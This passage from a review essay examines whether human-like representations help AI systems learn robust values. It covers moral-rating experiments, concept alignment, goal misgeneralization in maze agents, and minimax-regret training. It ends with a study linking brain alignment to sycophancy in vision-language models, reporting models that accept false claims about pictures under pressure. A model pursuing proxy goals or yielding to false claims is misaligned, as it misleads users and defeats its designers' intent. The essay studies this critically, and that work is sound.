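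They also relate the departure to the correlation ρ between the learner's similarities and the human ones. If both sets of similarities have the same standard deviation σ, the differences between them have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). This is zero when ρ is 1, about 0.45σ when ρ is 0.9, and σ when ρ is 0.5, so it grows fastest as ρ first falls below 1.

In this theory, "error" means the distance from what a learner with human similarities would predict, not from the rating people would actually give. If people rated refusing to pay the driver at 5, the first learner's prediction of 22 would be far off too, but the theory would count its error as zero. We can't tell from the algebra whether human similarities lead to human ratings, so the case for human-like representations depends on experiments.

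### Fifty actions and ten kinds of rating

Wynn and colleagues began with a simulation. They gave imaginary actions morality scores between −3 and 3, computed a "perfect" table of similarities from those scores, and then scrambled it by varying amounts. In more than 2,300 runs, learners with less scrambled tables earned more reward, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 for three types of learner. Learners with heavily scrambled tables did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately and uses no similarities. But the perfect table was computed from the values themselves, so the simulation mostly confirms that a learner does well when its representation already encodes the values it has to learn.

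Their main experiment used people's judgements. They rewrote 50 situations from the justice section of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, as short descriptions of actions, such as demanding a sticker from your mother because you were mean to your sister. They recruited 200 people online to rate the actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten qualities, such as morality, honesty and difficulty. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

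The learners' similarities came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers. The other four were GPT models, and the researchers asked them how related two actions were. A model's representational alignment was the correlation between its similarities and people's. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model, GPT-4, agreed with people only moderately.

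Each learner used one model's similarities and went through the same procedure:

1. At each step, the experimenters offered it ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25, and it chose one.
2. It received a reward close to the average human rating of that action and updated its readout.
3. After 1,000 steps, it stopped learning and chose in the same way among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried.

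The researchers ran this 100 times for each model and counted any action rated below 50 as bad. The table gives the correlations between a model's alignment with people and the average rating of the actions its learner chose. The last column measures alignment using only pairs of one learned action and one new one, whose similarities make up K\*.

| Quality | While learning | On new actions | On new actions, K\* pairs only |
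|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten qualities, learners with more human-like similarities chose better among the new actions, and the K\* pairs mattered most, as the theory predicted. The evidence for safer exploration is more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the better-aligned learners chose bad actions slightly more often while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions had ratings just below 50, and that these learners took far fewer severely bad ones.

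Difficulty is the exception, as the researchers found no statistically significant benefit on new actions and the correlation is slightly negative. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for a shared representation to help.

The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all the correlations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A correlation of 0.36 across 20 models can't give a p-value that low, so the calculation must be counting repeated runs of the same model as separate observations. The comparison includes at most 20 independent models, and several of those belong to the same family. A further test is more convincing because it changes the similarities directly. When the researchers gradually blended each embedding model's similarities with the human ones, performance improved for every model on every measure.

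The control experiment gave learners a reward with no moral content, the number of characters in an action's description. It also gave some of them a table in which two actions were similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. These are the average scores, with the text lengths rescaled to run from 0 to 100 like the ratings:

| Similarities from | Reward | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
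| People | Text length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |
| People | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| People | Difficulty | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Text length | Difficulty | 58.5 | 42.6 |

During learning, each table worked best for its own kind of reward, so human similarities aren't better for everything. On new actions, the length table did slightly worse than the human one even at predicting length, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to how they divided the actions. The difficulty rows also complicate the null result, because human similarities helped learners predict difficulty better than text length did, though text length is a weak baseline. The human table must therefore contain some information about difficulty that a model's overall agreement with people, between 0.06 and 0.40, doesn't track.

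### From moral ratings to robust values

This experiment supports a version of the claim Millidge relies on, that good features make values easy to learn. A robot that represented actions as people do would probably need fewer corrections from its owner, but its values would not necessarily be robust.

The experiment involved very little distribution shift. The new actions came from the same list of 50, in the same style and on the same kind of subject, and the researchers did not try to separate the intended goal from a proxy. The list contains an obvious proxy, since 23 of the descriptions begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", and many of these describe selfish or unreasonable behaviour. A learner that simply rated actions lower when it saw those two words would probably do fairly well on the new actions. It would also give a low rating to a harmless refusal, such as refusing to buy a winter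 jacket because it has no hood. To test value robustness, the researchers would need new actions that include many harmless refusals and many crimes described in polite language.

The learner also had nothing to perceive. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), in an earlier version that used 100 actions, says the researchers chose this kind of task partly to remove "the complexity of environment states". That was sensible for their purposes, but the learner never had to work out from a picture or a sentence that someone was stealing, because it was given the similarities between actions. The researchers didn't measure perceptual robustness, and a model that recognised coins and shopkeepers under any visual conditions wouldn't necessarily represent stealing a quarter as similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver.

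People's similarity judgements may also already contain their values. The survey asked people how similar two actions were, without telling them in what respect. Demanding a car from an orphanage and demanding a private jet from your neighbours are similar requests and similarly outrageous, and people probably took both into account. If they did, a learner using their answers received some moral judgement before its first reward. The null result for difficulty fits this explanation quite well, since difficulty is the only one of the ten qualities without an obvious good end and bad end.

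Wynn and colleagues say that the benefit appears even when the representations don't directly correlate with the values to be learned. They found it for nine of the ten qualities they tested, which gives the claim some support, though most of those nine probably overlap heavily. The researchers could test the claim by asking new participants to rate similarity while ignoring right and wrong. If the similarity ratings do contain moral judgements, that wouldn't be a problem for a designer who only wants the system to learn human values. But the system would then have got part of its values from people's judgements about actions, which better perception alone couldn't supply.

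Finally, the representations stayed frozen while the readout learned. Most agents that learn from reward adjust their representations at the same time, as the CoinRun agent did, so human-like similarities at the start of training might not last. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" and note that their raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States.

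### Whether shared concepts have to come first

A stronger claim is that a system can't learn human values until it shares human concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue for this using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out what someone wants from what they do. In their example, Alice prefers to get coffee from a bakery, but she can reach it only by walking through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

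The usual method looks for the reward function R that best explains a person's path ζ, assuming that the person plans with the true rules of the world, T:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

Rane and colleagues let the observer infer two things together, the reward and the simplified version of the world, T̃, that the person may be planning with:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They show that ignoring T̃ can lower the observer's later performance by as much as γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between T and T̃, where R_max is the largest reward and γ again discounts later rewards. Since γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, the possible loss is much larger for an observer that plans further ahead. This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

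They then tested both methods on small mazes in which light blue squares, called notches, let a traveller pass through blocks that otherwise act as walls. In the hardest case, a simulated traveller preferred a pink goal but hadn't noticed the notches, so it reached that goal in only one of three mazes. The usual method confidently inferred that the traveller preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in this case, and at least 98% did in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the usual one, but these correlations cover only four scenarios, so they provide little basis for distinguishing the two methods.

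The observer that failed had a perfectly accurate map, which counts against inferring robust values from robust perception. Better eyesight could even make this mistake more likely. Suppose the household robot can see through the kettle's steam but its owner can't. She loses sight of a full cup of coffee and leaves the kitchen without it, and the robot concludes that she doesn't want it.

But the result doesn't show that the observer must share human concepts. The successful observer kept its accurate map and also considered that Alice might be using a worse one. It needed a model of her concepts, which a system could have while representing the world quite differently itself. "Prerequisite" therefore seems too strong unless it means only that the system must know how people think.

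Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the broader philosophical case in *Concept Alignment*. A young child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult may therefore disagree about a fair share even though both want to be fair. Better eyesight wouldn't settle this apparent disagreement about values, because the child already sees both glasses clearly. Rane and colleagues also caution that a match between a model's representations and people's doesn't guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human-like way. The same caution applies to the similarity tables in the experiment with moral actions.

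### Larger models

Retraining can make large vision models substantially more human-like. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, then used it to retrain several other models. The largest gains came on broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants. The original models chose the same picture as most people in 36% to 57% of these cases, and the retrained ones did so in 66% to 69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time. Before retraining, one model placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals.

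Human-like representations might help a system learn values. A robot that had learned not to hurt dogs and cats would be more likely to spare a lizard if it represented the lizard as an animal. However, the tests in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations* covered similarity judgements and recognition, and no model had to learn a preference, which is typical of the field. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives reasons for measuring human alignment that include few-shot learning, adversarial robustness and more human-like errors, but not learning values. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* still treats whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour as an open question.

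In current language models, the benefit may be small because other training has already taught them what people approve of. Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models a text version of their task, which listed past actions and rewards and asked for the next choice. Most models averaged fewer than one immoral choice while learning. Alignment with people still correlated with better choices, but only weakly (0.10 for reward and −0.16 for immoral actions). The researchers conclude that the task was too easy for these models.

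In a harder test, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*) trained four language models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. They then measured how far each change spread to 66 values, using scenarios that forced a choice between two values. If training on one value raised the share of choices that favoured another from a to a′, the spread was (a′ − a)/(1 − a). For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a spread of 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 1.

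They then tried to predict the spread before training from how similar the model's representations of the two values were. The best methods used the model's internal activity as it processed answers that followed a value and answers that went against it. These similarities correlated with the spread at 0.45. The similarity of the values' written descriptions was evidently a poor guide to whether a model would learn them together. It correlated with the spread at only 0.05, even though the embedding model used to measure it was one of the 20 in the experiment with moral actions.

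In a test much closer to value robustness, Liu and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted text into each version's conversations that made it seem to have already acted against its values. Versions trained on values with more similar representations were more likely to return to those values afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. So the structure of a model's representations does seem to affect how robust its values are, at least in this model with 8 billion parameters. But the experiment compared the model's representations only with each other, not with human ones.

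There is some evidence that language models and humans organize values in similar ways. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as kindness and tolerance close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared this circle with the directions that represent values inside language models, and found that the directions for compatible values tended to point the same way, while those for conflicting values had low or negative similarity. To test whether this resemblance affects robustness, researchers would have to move a model's values closer to the human arrangement and see whether the model then kept to them better under pressure. A closer match might not help, since people give in to pressure quite often.

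## What reinforcement-learning agents come to pursue

Language models go through so many stages of training that their preferences are hard to trace to a cause. Small agents in mazes are easier to study, because researchers can control exactly what the agents see and what earns a reward, train hundreds of them, and count which objects they go for. These experiments show that perception influences which goal an agent learns, but clear perception doesn't reliably lead it to the intended one.

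### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In CoinRun, the agent confused an object with a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared somewhere different in every maze, so place could not be the proxy. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

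The training rewards fitted both lines and yellow things, so the agent made a mistake only if its designers wanted lines specifically. A natural explanation for its strong preference for colour is that colour is directly present in the pixels, whereas the agent has to learn to detect shape. To investigate, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes.

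They first found that the line was often missing from the image the original agent received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 × 64, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. So part of the apparent preference for the gem may have come from the agent not seeing the line.

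The fault probably affected training too, since the yellow line would also have vanished from many training mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned to approach the line and also learned a rule such as "follow the left wall", which can lead it to a goal it can't see. This would fit the enabling version, in which poor perception during training leaves an agent with the wrong habit.

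But the fault doesn't fully explain the preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the task with mazes of 5 × 5 squares, in which the agent could see the shapes of both objects. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and made the gem exactly the same yellow as the line from training. The first agent they trained in the new mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

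### Relying on one colour channel

The smaller mazes cut the training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which also determined their training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference despite being just as good at solving mazes. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

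The explanation seems to lie in how the agents receive colour. A digital picture consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line on a black background using the red channel, the green channel or both, and all of these work equally well in training. They can lead to different choices in the test:

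| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | It can see both, and may choose the line for its shape | It can't see the line, so it chooses the gem |
| Green | It can't see the line, so it chooses the gem | It can see both, and may choose the line for its shape |

An agent that relies on the green channel seems to pursue colour in one test and shape in the other, although it pursues the same feature in both.

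To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Each agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

The researchers had expected a closer relationship, and some of their agents don't fit the explanation. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where it is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, which the researchers say they can't explain.

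Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who tested only a few agents could easily miss one like this.

These results support the idea that perception shapes goals, since an arbitrary difference in how agents detected the line changed what they pursued later. People can't consciously attend to the red and green signals separately, so a visual system that combined them as ours does might remove this particular difference. Even then, the agent couldn't learn from its visual system whether its designers cared about yellow things or lines.

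### Two hundred and ninety-eight agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the seed and mostly kept the goal fixed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead varied what agents had trained on and asked whether that history predicts their later preferences.

The agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes towards an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Goals could be black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Each maze square measured 16 × 16 pixels in the agent's input image, so objects didn't disappear as they had in the 2022 maze.

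Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, for a total of 108 agents. Another 190 agents brought the total to 298, and the added training included mazes that also contained an unrewarded distractor object. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which gave 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. They put every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

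Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between pairs like these, so they might have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the scores describe the agent well, the probability that it chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

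Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences about objects they had never been rewarded for reaching. This figure does not measure how well an agent's training predicts its choices.

The preferences followed three main patterns:

- *Shape usually counted for more than colour.* An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least.
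- *Early values persisted.* An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded it for either.
- *Old values got in the way of new ones.* An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

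Persistence gives the enabling version some support, because a value that an agent learned through a perceptual mistake might survive further training on a different goal. But Brown and Young didn't test this, since none of their agents had faulty perception.

### How a value spreads

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It doesn't simulate the agent's network, which has 4.8 million adjustable numbers. It describes an agent's values with ten numbers and works out how training should change them:

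1. Each object has a list of ten features, φ, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 for everything else.
2. The agent's values are the ten numbers w, and an object is worth V(φ) = φ · Sw. Here S is the saliency matrix, a table that controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
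3. In a maze that contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^V / (1 + e^V).
4. Training changes w in small steps that increase J = P + τh(P). The entropy h(P) is largest when P is one half, so this term stops V from growing without limit, and τ sets its strength.
5. The direction of steepest increase is (1 − τV) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. So w moves only along Sᵀφ, and it stops when V = 1/τ.

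Brown and Young fit S, τ and the starting value of w to the agents' observed choices. The best-fitting τ was 0.698. At that value, the goal's final value is about 1.43 and the agent has an 81% chance of reaching it.

Training on φ also changes the value of every other object φ′. If w starts at zero and training runs until it stops, then

V(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The matrix SSᵀ measures similarity, so an object gains value in proportion to its similarity to the goal. The earlier example of the coin and the end of the level is a special case in which each feature has its own strength and doesn't affect the other.

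Brown and Young's fitted values show how this works for an agent trained on a red cross. In SSᵀ, red has a strength of 4.516, cross has 8.882, and their interaction is −0.414. The goal's similarity to itself is therefore 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570. The corresponding sum for a blue cross and the red cross is 7.866, so the blue cross gets 7.866/12.570, or about 63%, of the goal's value. For a red diamond, the sum is 3.662 and the share is about 29%, so the agent should prefer the blue cross.

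The same calculation for every object that shares exactly one feature with the goal gives these averages:

| Agent trained on | Same shape, another colour | Same colour, another shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 66% of the goal's value | 28% |
| Red diamond | 46% | 59% |

In the model, crosses are more salient than red, and red is more salient than diamonds, whose strength is 3.500. The model therefore reproduces the reversal between the two agents without a rule that shape matters more than colour.

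The model also explains why early values persist. A second stage of training moves w only along Sᵀφ for the new goal, and only far enough to supply the value that goal still lacks. If the agent trains first on the red diamond and then on the red cross, the cross starts with 42% of the value it needs because it is red, so the second stage supplies only the other 58%. By the end, a blue cross has about 20% of the red cross's value, compared with 63% for an agent trained on the red cross alone. This resembles blocking in animals, where a cue that already predicts a reward prevents learning about a new cue.

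The red diamond, the old goal, had its full value after the first stage and gains another 0.58 × 29%, or about 17%, from the second. On this simplified calculation, the agent ends up valuing its old goal more than its new one. The new goal is still valuable enough that the agent would usually reach it when nothing else was there, so tests that offered only that goal wouldn't reveal the preference.

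To measure the model's accuracy, Brown and Young compared its predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tested simpler versions:

| Model | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Features don't affect one another | 0.177 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 |
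| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |

The best possible result for any model that adds up feature values is 0.125, obtained by fitting separate values directly to each agent's choices. The full model uses an agent's training history to predict which object it prefers. It is right in 79% of clear cases when the measure leaves out the outcome in which the agent reaches neither object, and in 88% when the measure includes it. The model also predicts well for agents with two stages of training when fitted only to agents with one. Including the order of the stages hardly improves the overall predictions, so either order has little effect or the model captures its effects poorly.

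S summarises what the visual network contributes to the agent's goals. A different network would have a different S, so the same rewards could produce different preferences. But Brown and Young inferred S from what the agents chose, without measuring how strongly the network represented each feature. The fitted numbers may therefore partly reflect something other than perception, such as how the agents learned to move.

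The study was also limited to one network architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. It used only one random seed for each training history, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can change an agent's preference. Brown and Young reply that their many overlapping training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That seems reasonable for the averages, but less so for individual agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross.

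### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

The 2022 agent followed colour, while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape. One likely reason is that the original agent could barely see shapes. Even when the red line remained after the shrinking in the largest mazes, it covered only a few pixels, hardly enough to tell a line from a gem. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, though, because most agents also chose the yellow gem in the rebuilt mazes, where each square was about 12 pixels wide.

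The colours may matter more. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so agents can detect it in different ways, and those that rely on green cannot see a red line. Brown and Young's red and blue each use only one channel, so this difference between agents cannot arise. The apparent preference for colour in the first study may often be a failure to detect the other object. When the line was green, many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the object with the right shape.

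The particular shapes matter too. Brown and Young's own red-diamond agent preferred colour, so shape didn't always beat colour even within their study. If a line is no more salient to these networks than a diamond, their model would predict a preference for colour in the 2022 maze.

The studies also used different networks and backgrounds, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Brown and Young attribute their result partly to their use of convolutional networks, which earlier work found to favour shape when classifying objects. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used convolutional networks, so convolution alone can't explain the difference.

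### Changing the training levels instead

Another way to improve an agent's goal is to leave its perception alone and change what it trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed this idea using *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets in a level than the best possible agent would:

regret = (best possible return) − (the agent's return)

An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret in "distinguishing" levels, where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions, and no regret in levels where they require the same ones. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels, so rare distinguishing levels have little influence. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise its regret there. If a mouse heads for the corner of a maze and ignores the cheese,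 the adversary keeps presenting mazes with the cheese outside the corner.

Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can fail. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their share in later use, and ε how far from optimal an agent can be and still count as well trained. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and an agent that pursues the proxy can lose more than C in a distinguishing level. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training, so it counts as well trained if α ≤ ε. In later use, its average loss can exceed βC. For example, if α is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, an agent that loses at most 0.01 on average in training can lose more than 0.72 on average in later use.

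The second theorem covers agents that can see exactly which level they are in. Such an agent could, in principle, act optimally in every level, with no regret. If minimax-regret training gets within ε of zero regret, the agent's average regret is at most ε for every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. This guarantee holds even if no one knows the proxy in advance.

Both theorems assume that the agent observes the level perfectly. The first is therefore a formal counterexample to the direct version, because an agent with perfect perception can still pursue the wrong goal. For agents that can't observe everything, the guarantee weakens by the smallest regret that any agent with the same limited view could achieve. Better perception could reduce that term, but it wouldn't replace the search for levels that distinguish the goals.

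Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze worlds. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one and on a dish in another. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the proxy goal was to collect keys for their own sake. The agents received each maze as a grid of true-or-false values, so no fog, shading or perspective could confuse them.

The agents still learned the wrong goals under ordinary training. In the corner world and the keys world, they misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with even fewer. The strongest method, which could edit levels and used the best possible return in each, was very robust in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers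 tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

An adversary doesn't normally know the best possible return, so a more realistic method estimated it from the highest return any agent had achieved in that level during training. In the world with the keys, agents rarely happened to get high returns in distinguishing levels, so the estimates were misleading. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

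The approach also needs correct rewards in the unusual levels. For the household robot, someone would have to include full cups in its training and mark removing them as a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases. They also cite a warning from Ngo and colleagues that making a system's capabilities more robust without fixing its goal could make the outcome worse. Perception is one of those capabilities.

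### Robust vision modules in agents

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether brain-like perception affects the goals agents learn, by comparing agents with and without a V1-like front end or a network trained on brain recordings.

*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) comes close in its design. Its agents live in a simulated three-dimensional world and see through a network with a brain-like architecture, whose layers represent photoreceptors, two later stages of the retina, the relay to the cortex, and V1. They also receive a signal for how full they are, so an object's value can depend on the agent's state as well as the object's appearance. The actor and critic are both linear readouts of the same internal state. These agents would suit a test like the one with the coin because researchers could change the visual layers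 without changing the readouts.

More work exists on conventional vision models pretrained on large image collections. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) put a pretrained network into agents and tested them with altered colours, moving backgrounds and unfamiliar robot shapes. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) compared 15 pretrained models on ten simulated tasks, with changes in lighting, texture and surrounding objects. Models designed for robot control didn't necessarily perform well under these changes.

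Among the transformer models in the second study, the best predictor of success was how well a model separated objects from their surroundings without being specifically trained to do so. This predicted success better than a preference for shape over texture, which researchers often treat as a sign of human-like vision. The result is useful for choosing a robot's visual system. But like the corruption tests for classifiers, these tests measured whether the robot could still do its task when the scene looked different. An agent could pass them all while pursuing a proxy for the intended goal, if that proxy was present in every test.

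Other work borrows from the brain's planning instead of its vision. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes agents that imagine future states, some of them impossible, and then try to reach them. He added a component that learns to reject impossible targets, as a healthy person rejects a delusion, and argues that this also reduces goal misgeneralization. It probably helps when the agent can't achieve the wrong goal, but it wouldn't help the CoinRun agent, whose wrong goal, the end of the level, is reachable.

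Some recent robots that combine rich pretrained perception with instructions in ordinary language also take shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robot controllers built on models already trained to relate pictures to text. During training, a visual cue always matched the instruction. When the two conflicted in the test, the ordinary controller followed the cue and did the wrong task. As with the coin and the wall, nothing in training had favored the instruction over the cue.

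*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that such a robot's internal activity can reveal which object an instruction names even when the robot doesn't use that information to guide its arm. Changing the activity is a better test of whether the robot uses it. In one controller, π0.5, other researchers replaced the internal representation of the image with one from a run under a different instruction. This could redirect the arm to the other object, so the representation affected what the robot reached for, at least in that controller.

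## Evidence from language and vision-language models

The closest thing to a direct test of the inference comes from vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and reply in text. Shah and colleagues suggested that brain alignment and resistance to sycophancy might share a cause. They measured both in 12 models and found a correlation in the direction they expected. But 12 models is a very small sample, and their sycophancy test can't distinguish a model that uses the picture from one that disagrees with everything.

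### Brain alignment and false claims about pictures

They measured brain alignment with fMRI scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They used the usual linear map to predict the scanned brain activity from each model's vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language part to use. A model's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, calculated separately for each of six groups of brain regions, one of which covers the early visual areas V1 to V3 and human V4.

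To measure sycophancy, they gave each model 6,400 prompts. Each prompt made a false claim about a photograph, and the model had to agree or disagree. The claims misnamed an object, got its colour or size wrong, denied that a visible object was there, miscounted, or backed a falsehood with an appeal to authority. They came in ten levels of persuasion, from a plain assertion to invented statistics. If the model disagreed, a follow-up message pressed the point. Let a be the share of claims that a model accepts at once, and c the share of the rest that it accepts under pressure. Its sycophancy rate is then

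a + (1 − a)c.

For a model called LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a was 0.096 and c was 0.560, which gives a rate of about 0.602.

The models gave in at rates from 3.7% to 99.5%. Brain alignment averaged over all regions had no statistically significant relation to these rates (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). Alignment with the early visual areas had a correlation of −0.441, so models that matched those areas better tended to give in less. The correlations were close to zero for regions that respond to faces, bodies and words.

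Shah and colleagues explain this by noting that the early areas mostly encode edges, orientations and positions. A model that keeps such detail should have stronger evidence against a false claim. The strongest correlation in the study, −0.597, was for claims that denied a visible object, which fits that explanation.

### How firm the correlation is

Twelve models is a very small sample for a correlation of this size. Shah and colleagues shuffled the sycophancy rates among the models 10,000 times, and 7.1% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as negative as the observed one (a one-tailed p of 0.071). A two-tailed test, which also counts strong positive correlations, would give a p-value of about 0.15. Shah and colleagues put more weight on a bootstrap confidence interval, which runs from −0.740 to −0.031 and barely excludes zero. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few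 data points.

They also recalculated the correlation 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and it was always negative. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001. That would be right if the 12 results were independent, but any two share 10 of their 11 models. The correlation for regions that respond to places passed the same check, although its p-value was 0.316. Without PaliGemma2-10B, which had the least brain-like early vision and the highest sycophancy rate, the main correlation shrinks to −0.325.

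The result for denied objects comes from a table of 30 correlations, one for each combination of brain region and type of claim. Thirty tests of noise would give 1.5 results below p = 0.05 on average, and this table has one, at p = 0.040. The threshold should be about 0.0017 to allow for 30 tests. Shah and colleagues use 0.0083, the threshold for six tests, and the result doesn't meet that either. The effect is also not clearly visual, because appeals to authority, the one social type of claim, correlated with early visual alignment about as strongly (−0.413) as misnamed objects did (−0.409).

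Comparing models with the same family of vision encoder removes some of the other differences between them:

| Encoder family | Model | Early visual alignment | Accepted at once | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-ViT | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-ViT | Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| CLIP-ViT | Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.338 | 3.9% | 23.5% |
| CLIP-ViT | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.356 | 9.6% | 60.2% |
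| SigLIP | SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
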